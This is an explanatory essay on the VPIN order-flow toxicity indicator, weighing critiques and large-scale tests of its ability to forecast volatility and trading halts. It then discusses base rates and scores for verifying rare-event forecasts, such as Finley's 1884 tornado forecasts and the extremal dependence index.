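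VIX looked very different when Andersen and Bondarenko, in their reply to VPIN's inventors, divided it by its average over the previous 21 days. At 2:00 p.m. this ratio was close to its 99th percentile, while bulk VPIN was at about its 80th. The ratio had also reached high percentiles much earlier in the day than VPIN did.

This does not make the ratio a good crash indicator. The critics chose it after the crash, although they say they tried no other averaging period. They also give its percentile among readings but not the number of days on which it had been as high, a count they had asked for with VPIN. But the comparison does undermine the idea that VPIN picked up a danger that familiar measures missed, because a published index divided by its monthly average gave a more extreme reading sooner.

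## Did VPIN add anything to what traders could already see?

Large price swings come in spells, so a turbulent day usually follows another. Anything that rises in turbulent markets, such as trading volume, the number of quotes or the gap between buying and selling prices, will therefore predict volatility to some extent. VPIN's inventors showed that large price moves were more common after high readings. Simpler measures have the same property, so a trader cannot judge from that result whether VPIN is worth watching.

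VPIN's incremental value is how much it improves a forecast that already uses simple, available predictors. An analyst can measure this by forecasting with those predictors alone, then adding VPIN and checking how much the errors shrink. Sometimes they hardly shrink, as would happen with the grid's load index if temperature alone picked out the same weeks.

Andersen and Bondarenko argue that VPIN's formula mostly picks up trading speed and price swings, which traders can already see, and has little to do with the balance of buying and selling.

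### How faster trading raises VPIN

Because the inventors label trades one minute at a time, a bucket that fills quickly gives buying and selling less chance to cancel out. Andersen and Bondarenko show how large this effect can be with an invented bucket of 1,000 contracts. The trades come in six blocks, in this order:

| Block | Contracts | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.01 |
| 2 | 200 | 10.02 |
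| 3 | 200 | 10.02 |
| 4 | 300 | 10.01 |
| 5 | 100 | 10.01 |
| 6 | 100 | 10.00 |

The price was 10.01 just before the first block, and the previous minute counted as buying. When the price does not change over a minute, the tick rule repeats its last label. With one block per minute, the first three blocks count as buying and the last three as selling. Buying and selling total 500 contracts each, so the imbalance is zero.

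Now suppose the same trades happen in the same order and at the same prices, only faster:

| Trading speed | One-minute bars in the bucket | Buying | Selling | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 times | 3 | 300 | 700 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 2 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 times | 2 | 800 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 5 times | 2 | 900 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 6 times | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

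At six times the original speed, all the trades fall within one minute. The price ends that minute lower than it began, so all 1,000 contracts count as selling. The imbalance also depends on where the minute boundaries fall, so it does not rise with every increase in speed. If we instead label the trades in groups of 200 contracts, the imbalance is 0.20 at every speed.

To find the general pattern, Andersen and Bondarenko calculated the average imbalance if a coin flip decided each bar's label and all bars were the same size. With one bar, the imbalance is always 1. With two bars, the labels match half the time, giving 1, and cancel half the time, giving 0, so the average is 0.5. Four bars give 0.375 and ten give about 0.25. For a large number of bars, Q, the average is approximately

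expected imbalance ≈ √(2 / (πQ))

so four times as many bars give half the imbalance.

In regular trading hours, a bucket in the sample contained eight or nine bars on average, with a range from one to 30. If a coin flip decided whether each bar counted as buying or selling, the expected imbalance would be about 0.14 with 30 bars, 0.27 with eight and 0.5 with two. So if trading sped up and the number of bars per bucket fell from eight to two, the expected imbalance would nearly double, even if buyers and sellers were as evenly matched as before. Bars of unequal size raise it further. If one of two bars holds 90 percent of the volume, the expected imbalance is 0.9.

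Easley and colleagues argued in 2012 that multiplying every bar's volume by the same amount leaves the expected imbalance unchanged. But their derivation assumes that the imbalance is spread evenly through the bucket, so it ignores how imbalances in different bars cancel out. A footnote in the same paper reports that the measured imbalance fell from 0.52 to 0.25 of the bucket as the average number of bars per bucket rose from one to 30. Easley and colleagues considered this unimportant for bars of reasonable length. They also compare VPIN only with its own past values, so a permanent change of scale would not matter. However, the scale changes from hour to hour with the speed of trading.

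Those figures come from the bulk method, which avoids the tick rule's extremes. But this method also makes VPIN depend directly on volatility, because it compares each price change with a typical change over the whole sample. If price changes follow a normal distribution and volatility doubles, the share of minutes that the method treats as at least 90 percent imbalanced rises from 10 to 41 percent. Bulk VPIN therefore rises with both trading speed and volatility, which usually increase together.

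### VPIN without the buying and selling

To separate trading speed from trade direction, Andersen and Bondarenko built an "uninformed" version of VPIN that ignores direction. It replaces each bucket's measured imbalance with the average imbalance that coin flips would give for that number of bars, then averages the latest 50 buckets as usual. For example, buckets with eight, eight, four and two bars would have values of 0.27, 0.27, 0.375 and 0.5, which average about 0.36. The calculation uses no prices. They also made a second version that allows for bars of different sizes.

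These benchmarks had correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 with tick-rule VPIN, although they should be poor substitutes for it if VPIN measures toxic order flow. The benchmark with the 0.80 correlation accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in VPIN. Some of the remainder is noise from the arbitrary starting point of the first bucket, since averaging over 400 starting points raised the correlation to 0.86. On 6 May 2010 the benchmarks surged along with VPIN during and after the crash, so trading speed alone was enough to produce the spike.

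### Forecasting volatility

Andersen and Bondarenko then compared how well several measures forecast volatility over the next 50 buckets, which is about one average trading day. They measured volatility as the average size of the price change per bucket, ignoring direction, between January 2008 and July 2010. R² is the share of the variation in volatility that a forecast accounts for:

| Predictors | R² |
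|---|---|
| Tick-rule VPIN | 8.0% |
| Uninformed benchmark | 27.2% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 33.6% |
| Bulk VPIN | 39.3% |
| VIX | 78.4% |
| VIX and tick-rule VPIN | 79.0% |
| VIX and volume | 80.5% |
| VIX, volume, benchmark and tick-rule VPIN | 80.5% |

The benchmark forecast volatility more than three times as well as tick-rule VPIN. The only difference between them is that VPIN uses the direction of trades, so including direction made the forecast worse.

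Adding tick-rule VPIN to a forecast based on VIX raised R² by 0.6 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Adding volume instead raised it by 2.1 points, and once the forecast included both VIX and volume, VPIN's contribution was indistinguishable from zero. When the forecast used only volume and VPIN, VPIN's coefficient was negative, meaning that at equal volume, the market was slightly calmer after higher VPIN readings.

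VIX also did better than VPIN over the next single bucket, typically a few minutes of trading, even though VIX is a month-ahead measure and VPIN's inventors wanted warnings of trouble within hours. Its R² was 21.3 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for bulk VPIN and 2.4 percent for the tick-rule version. Replacing VPIN with its percentile, as the inventors recommend, lowered the 50-bucket R² of bulk VPIN from 39.3 to 35.8 percent.

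These regressions test forecasts of ordinary volatility, and a measure scores better on them if it follows slow changes such as the long turbulent spell of the 2008 financial crisis. An indicator could do badly on them and still rise before rare crashes. Andersen and Bondarenko acknowledge that VPIN might be uninformative in calm markets but useful when order flow turns toxic, and that their sample is too short to test this properly.

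### Why the relationship reverses

Labelling trades in groups of equal volume removes the link with trading speed and fits the inventors' idea that markets should be measured by volume instead of by the clock. But it also changed VPIN's correlation with later volatility from positive to negative. The correlation between tick-rule VPIN and the size of the price change over the next 50 buckets was 0.09 with one-minute bars, −0.15 with groups of 5,000 contracts, −0.24 with groups of 1,000, and −0.35 with single transactions. On 6 May none of these versions reached an unusual level. The single-transaction version stayed flat during the crash and fell as prices recovered.

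Part of the explanation is how the tick rule treats unchanged prices. In a calm market, the price often stays the same from one group of trades to the next, so the rule repeats its last label. Long runs of one label produce a large imbalance. When the price moves up and down, the labels alternate and cancel out. In groups of 1,000 contracts, the label matched the previous one 67 percent of the time, and less often on days when VIX was high.

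Trades also tend to be smaller in volatile markets, so each bucket contains more of them and more of the buying and selling cancels out. Andersen and Bondarenko consider both explanations incomplete.

The tick rule's errors cannot fully explain the negative relationship between VPIN and later volatility, because the relationship is also negative when the labels are nearly perfect. In *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification*, Andersen and Bondarenko used exchange files that list the best offers to buy and sell alongside every trade. In one example, the lowest offer to sell was for 99 contracts at 1289.75. Five contracts then traded at that price and the offer shrank to 94, so the buyer must have started the trade. They could identify which side started the trade in over 99.95 percent of trades in normal electronic trading, and VPIN calculated from those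 labels was higher before calm periods than before volatile ones.

### Which method labels trades correctly?

Easley and colleagues, who invented VPIN, had seen something similar and drew the opposite conclusion. When they labelled each trade individually as a buy or a sell, VPIN rose before the flash crash but fell to unusually low levels right after it and stayed there while the market climbed more than 4 percent. A low VPIN implies that buying and selling are balanced, which they thought very unlikely during such a rise, so they blamed mislabelled trades.

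VPIN's inventors had reasons to distrust labels that marked individual trades as buyer- or seller-initiated in fast markets. E-mini quotes changed about 3.4 million times on an average day in May 2010. The best offers often changed several times between trades, so a buyer could have initiated one trade and a seller another at the same price. Traders also split large orders into many small ones. The inventors said they aimed to measure the overall imbalance between buying and selling, and that labelling every trade correctly was hopeless.

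The exchange files largely solve the problem of changing quotes, since they show which offer each trade met. VPIN's inventors had written that it could be calculated with better data on buying and selling. Andersen and Bondarenko report that, measured against these files, the tick rule mislabelled 2.3 percent of volume when applied to single trades, while the one-minute bulk method mislabelled 8.3 percent. The bulk method's errors grew with volatility. It also showed large imbalances at the start and end of the trading day and small ones around noon, which is the usual pattern of volume and volatility, although the true imbalance was flat across the day.

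Independent researchers found the same ranking in shares. *Evaluating trade classification algorithms* (Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko, 2015) compared the bulk method with the tick rule and another conventional rule. Both conventional rules labelled trades more accurately and gave more accurate estimates of VPIN, even for the most heavily traded shares.

But the eager side of a trade may not be the informed side. A trader with private information can post an offer and wait for somebody to accept it, and then even a perfect record of who started each trade would misidentify the informed trader. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2016) pursued this argument in *Discerning information from trade data* and found that the tick rule and the bulk method were both fairly good at identifying the eager side, but that the bulk method's results were more closely related to indirect signs of informed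 trading.

Panayides, Shohfi and Smith (2019), in *Bulk volume classification and information detection*, independently support this view. They studied European shares for which they knew who had started each trade. The bulk method sometimes identified this less accurately than other methods, but only its results were related to proxies for informed trading. It may therefore be better at detecting informed traders. We should treat this evidence cautiously, though, because the bulk method uses price changes. Its results could be correlated with any proxy that also moves with price changes, even if informed trading didn't cause the correlation.

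This dispute matters much more for interpreting VPIN than for judging how well it forecasts. Even if bulk VPIN detects informed traders, its R² is 39 percent against 78 percent for VIX, so a trader who wanted to forecast volatility would still start with VIX.

### Could toxicity cause the volume?

The inventors' theory also gives a reason to object to the benchmark. They measure time by volume because they expect important news to bring "unbalanced or accelerated trade". If toxic order flow makes people trade faster, subtracting the effect of trading speed removes part of the signal, and a high correlation between VPIN and the benchmark would not count against VPIN.

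Andersen and Bondarenko accept that trading speed may respond to toxicity, and even that the trading pattern of 6 May might never occur without it. Their regressions cannot rule this out, so they do not show that VPIN is unrelated to toxicity. But if VPIN only reflects volume, it adds nothing to traders' forecasts, because they can already see volume without calculating VPIN.

### Did the critics test the right claim?

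Easley and colleagues' complaint that the critics tested the wrong method also applies to the forecasts. The 8 percent figure is for the older tick-rule version of VPIN. Bulk VPIN beat both volume and the benchmark, and Easley and colleagues cited that result as evidence for their index.

The critics' original draft did not cover the bulk method, but the published article did. Andersen and Bondarenko reply that the benchmark is a control, not a rival measure of toxicity, so beating it is only a minimum requirement. They attribute bulk VPIN's better result to the price changes in its formula, which in effect make it a rough measure of current volatility. If they are right, VPIN should add nothing to a forecast that already includes a direct measure of recent price moves. They tested this on their longer sample, which began in 2006, and found that bulk VPIN did not improve the forecast once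 it included trading activity and realised volatility, which is computed from prices. This is stronger evidence against the current version of VPIN than the 8 percent figure.

The inventors also made a narrower claim, that persistently high VPIN precedes volatility caused by toxicity. In their 2012 paper, using readings averaged over 250 buckets, they found that VPIN had been in its top quarter before 84 percent of the single-bucket price moves larger than 0.75 percent. If VPIN were unrelated to large moves, we would expect about 25 percent. The critics' regressions concern average volatility, so they do not directly test this result. But the inventors did not report how often VIX, volume or realised volatility had been in its own top quarter before the same moves, so we cannot tell from the 84 percent figure whether VPIN added anything to those measures.

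Limiting the claim to toxic volatility also makes it harder to test. On 8 June 2011, natural gas futures suddenly fell 8.1 percent after hours and bounced back within seconds, while VPIN was fairly low. Because the *Financial Times* had reported that traders suspected a mistyped order or a faulty algorithm, VPIN's inventors presented the episode as an example of volatility that toxicity had not caused, rather than as a failure of the indicator. Without outside evidence like this, anyone could dismiss a missed crash as the wrong kind of crash, so a fair test needs a way to identify toxic episodes that does not rely on VPIN.

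## What did larger tests of VPIN find?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one futures contract, the E-mini, and one crash. Two research groups have tested VPIN on far more data. Computer scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran it on 94 futures contracts and concluded that it predicts volatility well. Three Spanish economists checked it against 6,740 trading halts and concluded that it misses most of them. Both results can be true because the groups tested VPIN against very different events.

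### What the 7 percent error rate measures

Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2013), in *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility*, analysed about 3 billion trades from January 2007 to July 2012, in contracts ranging from share indices and currencies to gold and pork bellies. They report that VPIN, with the best settings, had a "false positive rate" of about 7 percent.

An alarm began whenever VPIN rose above a threshold. The researchers then measured the largest price move between any two moments within the horizon, which would catch even a crash that quickly reversed. They compared this move with the average for 10,000 random windows of the same length. If the move after the alarm was no larger than average, they counted the alarm as false.

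Their figure is therefore the share of alarms that were false, or one minus precision, where an event is a price swing of above-average size. Wu and colleagues do not report the base rate of such swings, but it must be high. If swing sizes were symmetrically distributed around their average, half of all windows would contain an event. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a few very large swings raise the average, but even a random alarm would often be right.

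The group's list of alarms for the S&P 500 contract shows that this event, an above-average swing, is far from a crash. The alarms fell on 28 days, and 21 of those were between 29 September and 20 November 2008, when markets were already obviously turbulent. One was 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. If only a flash crash counted as the event, 27 of the 28 alarm days would be false, even assuming that the alarm on 6 May came in time.

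### Searching 16,000 combinations of settings

Calculating VPIN requires choosing how many buckets to use per day, how many of them to average and how to price each group of trades. The Berkeley group varied these choices along with the threshold, the horizon and the curve that splits volume into buying and selling, which gave 16,000 combinations. Averaged over the 94 contracts, the share of false alarms was about 7 percent for the best combinations, 20 percent for the median one and above 50 percent for 70 of them.

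The 7 percent is probably too optimistic, since the researchers picked the best settings and scored them on the same data. Even at the median, which does not have this problem, above-average swings followed about four alarms in five, so VPIN's link with volatility does not depend on careful tuning.

The alarm threshold mattered most. At the 90th percentile, where VPIN's inventors had suggested halting trading, 27 percent of alarms were false even with the best settings, meaning that the price swings that followed were of average size or less.

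Song, Wu and Simon (2014), in *Parameter Analysis of the VPIN (Volume synchronized Probability of Informed Trading) Metric*, used an optimisation program to search a wider range of parameter settings and cut the share of false alarms to 2.4 percent. But part of the reduction came from testing a different claim. The original index averaged a full day's trading, and its inventors said it gave two hours' warning of the flash crash. The optimised version averages about 8 percent of a day's trading and predicts volatility over the next 1 percent, which lasts a few minutes in a busy market.

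Song and colleagues also warn that a small change in the averaging window can drastically change the error rate. This sensitivity suggests that the settings may work on this data set but fail on another. Neither Berkeley paper reports testing the chosen settings on new data.

### Was it zero divided by zero?

Andersen and Bondarenko found the 7 percent unimpressive because turbulent days usually follow one another. They ran a similar test on S&P 500 futures, using current realised volatility in place of VPIN. When realised volatility was above a given percentile, they checked whether volatility over the following day was above the sample average.

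| Realised volatility above its | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|
| 70th percentile | 10.8% |
| 80th percentile | 3.0% |
| 90th percentile | 1.2% |
| 95th percentile | 0.0% |
| 99th percentile | 0.0% |

Wu and colleagues replied that no days had been above those two percentiles, so the critics had divided zero by zero and wrongly recorded the result as zero. The Berkeley study itself scored any setting that raised no alarms as 100 percent false.

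This objection is wrong. By definition, 5 percent of the days in a sample lie above its 95th percentile and 1 percent above its 99th, which makes 50 days and 10 days in a sample of 1,000. We can also work out a minimum from the table. An error rate of 1.2 percent at the 90th percentile requires at least 80 or so alarm days, because one false alarm among fewer days would give a higher rate. At least 40 days must then have been above the 95th percentile and about eight above the 99th, and above-average volatility followed every one of them.

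The misunderstanding may come from the Berkeley group's own method, which set thresholds by fitting a lognormal curve to each contract's VPIN values. If the curve fits badly, there may be no readings above the "99th percentile". Andersen and Bondarenko took their percentiles directly from the data, so this could not happen with their method.

Andersen and Bondarenko's comparison is limited because it covers one contract and a horizon of a full day, while the Berkeley figure is an average over 94 contracts, and its best settings mostly used a tenth of a day. They concede that some of the other contracts may be harder to forecast, so we can't conclude that realised volatility would beat VPIN on those. But if an indicator as simple as realised volatility can score so well, a low error rate on this event is weak evidence that VPIN adds anything. Neither side ran both indicators on all 94 contracts,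 which would have been a fairer comparison.

The two groups also argued about the study's independence, because VPIN's co-inventor Marcos López de Prado was a research affiliate of the Berkeley laboratory. Wu and colleagues answered that a CFTC commissioner had suggested the project more than a year before López de Prado became an affiliate, and that he was not directly involved in their publications. In their 2013 paper, however, they thank him for help without which they could not have started or finished the work. The missing benchmark would be a problem regardless of who had done the study.

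### 6,740 trading halts in Spain

Abad, Massot and Pascual (2017), in *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers*, tested VPIN on trading interruptions, which are closer to the use its inventors intended. The Spanish Stock Exchange interrupts trading in a share when its price moves too far, and holds an auction of about five minutes before trading resumes. One limit, usually between 4 and 8 percent, applies to the price change since the last auction. The other, between 1 and 10 percent, applies to the change since the last trade. From 2002 to 2013, shares in 45 companies hit these limits 6,740 times.

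An alarm began when a share's VPIN reached the 99th percentile of its own history and ended when it fell below the 85th. Only 4.5 to 9.9 percent of halts fell within an alarm, depending on how the researchers calculated VPIN. That percentage was lowest when they used the exchange's record of who started each trade.

Most alarms also passed without a halt. In 81 to 92 percent of them, the price stayed within 4 percent of the last auction price, the tightest limit the exchange sets for such moves. An exchange that replaced its price limits with VPIN would therefore have missed more than nine in ten of the price moves it wanted to stop, and would often have halted trading for no good reason.

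Still, VPIN did better than chance. With the bulk method, a typical share had 30 to 46 alarms lasting about five to seven hours each, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of trading time in total. Between 7 and 10 percent of the halts happened during those alarms, so halts were several times more common then than at other times. But both halts and high VPIN readings are more likely in turbulent markets, so an alarm based on realised volatility might have caught as many halts or more. Abad and colleagues did not report that comparison.

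### Did the alarms identify toxic trading?

VPIN's inventors can reply that most of the missed halts had nothing to do with toxicity. To check this without relying on VPIN, Abad and colleagues used three other signs of trouble for those who offer to trade:

- The spread, or gap between the best buying and selling prices, should widen as toxicity rises.
- The depth, which is the value of the offers on display, shrinks when traders withdraw.
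- The price impact is how far the price has moved one minute after a trade. A large impact suggests that whoever started the trade knew something.

In the first five minutes after a VPIN alarm, the spread was above the 99th percentile for ordinary days in 12 to 14 percent of cases. By chance this would happen 1 percent of the time, so VPIN contained some information. But more than 85 percent of alarms were not followed by such a jump in the spread, and unusually low depth was even less common.

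VPIN was more closely tied to volatility, but its alarms were poorly timed as warnings because volatility had often risen already. With one-minute bars, volatility was above its 99th percentile just before 50 percent of alarms and just after 39 percent of them. Trading volume in the five minutes before an alarm averaged about 16 standard deviations above normal, which supports Andersen and Bondarenko's argument that bursts of trading push VPIN up.

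The economists then compared halts during alarms with other halts. Spreads were wider and price impacts larger around the halts that VPIN had flagged, as the toxicity theory predicts. But volatility was higher around those halts too, and it could explain the difference. After they controlled for volatility before the halt, the result depended on how they had grouped trades when calculating VPIN:

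| Trades grouped by | Halts after a large move since the last auction | Halts after a sudden jump from the last trade |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No clear difference | Spread and impact still higher |
| Volume | Spread and impact still higher | Spread and impact still higher |
| Number of trades | Spread and impact still higher | No clear difference |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the differences "tend to vanish" once they control for volatility. That is true of depth, but spreads and price impacts remained higher in four of the six comparisons. The volume-based version, which is closest to the inventors' theory, passed both times. This may be the best independent evidence that VPIN can detect something besides volatility.

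VPIN would still make a poor trigger for halting trading. Even after the researchers tuned the volume-based version separately for each share, more than 80 percent of its alarms falsely signaled toxicity. Only 29 percent of the time-based version's alarms were also alarms in the volume-based version, so regulators using different versions could have halted trading on mostly different occasions.

### Why test an indicator on halts?

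Thousands of halts give a much better estimate of the hit rate than a single crash can. If the halts were independent, the margin of error on a hit rate of 8 percent would be less than one percentage point. The margin is wider in practice because halts cluster in turbulent periods, but no plausible correction for this would make the hit rate good. The exchange's rules also determine when a halt occurs, so researchers cannot pick the episodes that suit their argument.

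This test is weak because a halt in one share is a surrogate event, a smaller and more frequent failure that stands in for the rare one. Some halts happen without a cascade, when one large order meets unusually few offers. The auction may also stop a fall that would otherwise have spread. The Spanish exchange has no designated market makers, whereas the inventors' explanation of 6 May depends on market makers who take losses and leave the market. VPIN could therefore predict these halts poorly and still warn of another flash crash, but the Spanish data give no reason to expect that it would.

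### Later tests

VPIN's inventors have since used a stricter kind of test. In *Microstructure in the Machine Age*, Easley, López de Prado and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to test how well standard measures of trading, including VPIN, predict things such as volatility. They scored the predictions out of sample, meaning on data the program had not learned from. Some measures that explained the original data well predicted poorly, while others explained less but predicted better.

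That finding supports the inventors' view that measures of order flow can still be useful in markets dominated by fast computers. It is also a reason to distrust the Berkeley error rates, which come from the same data the researchers used to choose the settings. Because the predictions concerned everyday market conditions, their success would not show that VPIN warns of crashes.

In *Informed trading, investor beliefs consensus and volatility* (December 2025), Ferreruela and Martín tested VPIN on the shares of 32 Spanish companies, using data from 2019 and 2020, which include the market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. High volatility was almost as likely after low VPIN as after high VPIN. The slope of the order book, which measures how tightly offers to buy and sell cluster around the current price, predicted volatility much better. For large companies, volatility was in its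 lowest category more than 93 percent of the time when the slope was above roughly its 30th percentile.

However, Ferreruela and Martín did not test the original alarm. They ranked each VPIN reading against only the latest 50 readings, about one average day of trading. During a crisis that lasted weeks, a reading could be extreme by historical standards and still rank as ordinary. This could have hidden a real relationship between VPIN and volatility.

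### What is settled and what is still disputed

Both sides accept that above-average volatility tends to follow high VPIN readings. There is also strong evidence that VPIN is a poor replacement for price limits, and that its alarms depend heavily on settings for which the theory gives little guidance. On present evidence, traders and regulators have no good reason to prefer VPIN to VIX or realised volatility for forecasting volatility.

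Researchers still disagree about what VPIN measures. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a paper on how market makers protect themselves, reports that critics attribute VPIN's forecasting power largely to its correlation with trading intensity, and that VPIN's inventors dispute this. Traders who split up large orders make even uninformed trading look one-sided, so the paper compares its own measure of one-sided trading with a randomised benchmark. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a way to detect leaked information in prediction markets, describes VPIN as "more robust to changes in trading intensity", but Andersen and Bondarenko's tests with faster trading suggest the opposite.

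VPIN, or some version of it, may still rise before the rare crashes that toxic trading causes. None of these studies can rule that out, because none fixed one version and one threshold in advance and then scored them against realised volatility on later crashes. Abad and colleagues consider it an open question whether a tuned VPIN would work on new data, and a pivotal one for anyone who wants to use VPIN to halt markets.

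## Why are most alarms for rare events false?

In the Spanish test, between 81 and 92 percent of VPIN's alarms passed without a large price move. Even an excellent indicator can have a record like this if the event is rare enough. Quiet days vastly outnumber disasters, so a small error rate on quiet days can produce far more false alarms than there are disasters to predict.

### Precision and the base rate

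Suppose a market crashes on 1 day in 1,000, and an indicator has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. In 100,000 days there are 100 crashes, and the indicator catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5 percent of the 99,900 quiet days, or 4,995 days. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 1.8 percent.

To get a general formula, call the hit rate h, the false alarm rate f and the base rate b. On any given day, the chance of a correct alarm is hb and the chance of a false one is f(1 − b), so

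precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Catching every crash would raise precision only to 2 percent, while halving the false alarm rate would nearly double precision, to 3.5 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, f(1 − b) has to equal hb, which requires a false alarm rate of about 0.09 percent, or about one false alarm every four and a half years at 250 trading days a year. Even if an indicator never raised a false alarm, we would need about 13 years of quiet days to be 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate was below 0.09 percent.

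The same indicator looks very different when the event is more common:

| How often the event occurs | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 day in 2 | 94.7% |
| 1 day in 10 | 66.7% |
| 1 day in 100 | 15.4% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 0.2% |

The Berkeley group's event, an above-average price swing, belongs near the top of this table. For the rarer events further down, an indicator with low precision may still be useful. In the crash example, an alarm means the chance of a crash is 1.8 percent instead of 0.1 percent, a nearly eighteenfold increase.

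### Finley's tornado forecasts

Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran into this problem in 1884, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. From March to May, Finley used weather maps to predict whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. His pooled results were these:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
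|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado predicted | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado predicted | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6 percent. Two months after he published them, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that predicting no tornado every time would have been 98.2 percent accurate.

Of Finley's 100 tornado warnings, 28 were correct and 72 were false alarms. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been wrong in those 28 cases and right in the other 72, and so would have made 44 more correct predictions than Finley overall. A warning improves accuracy on average only if the chance of a tornado is above 50 percent, and hardly any warning of a rare event meets that standard.

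Yet Finley's forecasts had skill. Gilbert asked how many of Finley's tornado predictions would have come true if he had made them at random. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8 percent of cases, so 100 random predictions would have produced about two hits. Finley had 28, about 15 times as many as expected by chance (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have missed all 51 that occurred.

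Finley's monthly figures also show how much precision depends on the false alarm rate. His precision rose from 14 percent in March to 44 percent in April, although tornadoes became slightly less common. His hit rate improved from 46 to 79 percent, but the larger cause was a fall in his false alarm rate from 4.9 to 1.5 percent. Some of the forecasts counted as false alarms may have been correct. Finley warned that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the whole area, so some tornadoes may have gone unreported.

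### Which scores work for rare events?

Gilbert's objection started a search for better scores that is still going on. The common ones disagree sharply about Finley, about a forecaster who never gives a warning, and about the crash indicator from the start of this section:

| Score | Finley | Never a tornado | Crash indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0 | 0.85 |
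| Precision | 28% | No alarms | 1.8% |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.72 | Undefined | 0.93 |

The Peirce score, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed within months of Finley's paper, is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. It is zero on average for random forecasts and exactly zero for a forecaster who always gives the same answer. It is also independent of the base rate, as Ferro and Stephenson define this in *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011), because it can be calculated from those two rates alone. They compare this to a medical test, whose chance of detecting a disease in a sick patient stays the same however many people fall ill. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the Peirce score as its main yes-or-no measure for this reason.

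Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only score in the forecasting literature suited to rare and severe events. They compare two forecasters who each catch five events and make six mistakes in 511 forecasts. The first misses one event and raises five false alarms, and the second misses five events and raises one false alarm. Both are 98.8 percent accurate, but the first has a Peirce score of 0.82 and the second 0.50. Scoring the first higher seems right if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

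But the Peirce score can be far too high for an indicator whose alarms are mostly false. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, notes that the score approaches the hit rate when events are rare. That is why the crash indicator scores 0.85 even though 98 percent of its alarms are false. Finley had 54 times as many quiet cases as tornadoes, so one more hit would have outweighed 53 more false alarms. For the crash indicator, one more hit outweighs 998 more false alarms. These weights depend only on how rare the event is, and nobody has checked them against the harm caused by a miss or a false alarm.

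The area under the ROC curve has a similar weakness. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area is the chance that the indicator is higher on a randomly chosen crash day than on a randomly chosen quiet day, so 0.5 means no skill and 1 means perfect separation. Its advantage is that nobody can improve it by picking a convenient threshold. But the crash indicator has an area of about 0.98 if readings on crash days and quiet days follow normal distributions of equal width. Most of the curve is also irrelevant to anyone who has to act on the alarms. With a crash on 1 day in 1,000, every threshold with a false alarm rate above 5 percent has a precision below 2 percent, and those thresholds take up 95 percent of the graph's width.

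Precision and recall (another name for the hit rate) show the false alarms. Researchers often combine them into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 ignores correct negatives and doesn't correct for chance, so comparing its values across different events is of little use. Someone with no skill who raises an alarm every day for an event that happens half the time scores 0.67, compared with Finley's 0.37.

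Ebert and Milne object to precision as a measure of skill because it takes the predictions as fixed and measures how often events matched them, when a forecaster's job is to make predictions that match events. That is a good reason not to rank forecasters by precision. But precision still matters to a person who has just received an alarm, because it measures how likely the event is.

Ferro and Stephenson designed the extremal dependence index for a different difficulty, which is that most scores drift toward a meaningless limit as the event becomes rarer. They used 6,266 rainfall measurements from Eskdalemuir in Scotland and gradually raised the amount of rain that counted as an event. The hit rate and the false alarm rate both fell toward zero, so the forecasts looked worse on one measure and better on the other. The index compares how quickly the two rates shrink:

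index = (log f − log h) / (log f + log h)

The extremal dependence index (EDI) is zero when the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, as it would with random alarms, and approaches 1 as the false alarm rate falls far below the hit rate. In a made-up example, Ferro and Stephenson tripled the base rate while keeping the hit and false alarm rates the same. An older version of the index fell from 0.59 to 0.34, while the EDI stayed at 0.67. Croatian forecasters have since tested the EDI on winds, and Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) report in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)* that it assessed forecasts consistently for both rare and frequent events.

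Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating the index only after adjusting the threshold so that there are as many alarms as events. The crash indicator raises 51 alarms for every crash, so we can't use its score of 0.93. We would have to raise its threshold until it gave about 100 alarms in 100,000 days, and then see how many crashes it still predicted. No single score in the table is enough to judge an indicator for rare events, but all the scores can be calculated from the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate.

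### The Molchan diagram

Earthquake forecasters also have no natural period over which to count false alarms. Weather varies by the day, but an earthquake alarm can last a week or a decade. Kagan (2007) points out in *On earthquake predictability measurement* that longer alarms lead to a trivial result in which every event is predicted and no alarm is false. For example, a decade-long alarm is never false in a region that always has an earthquake within ten years.

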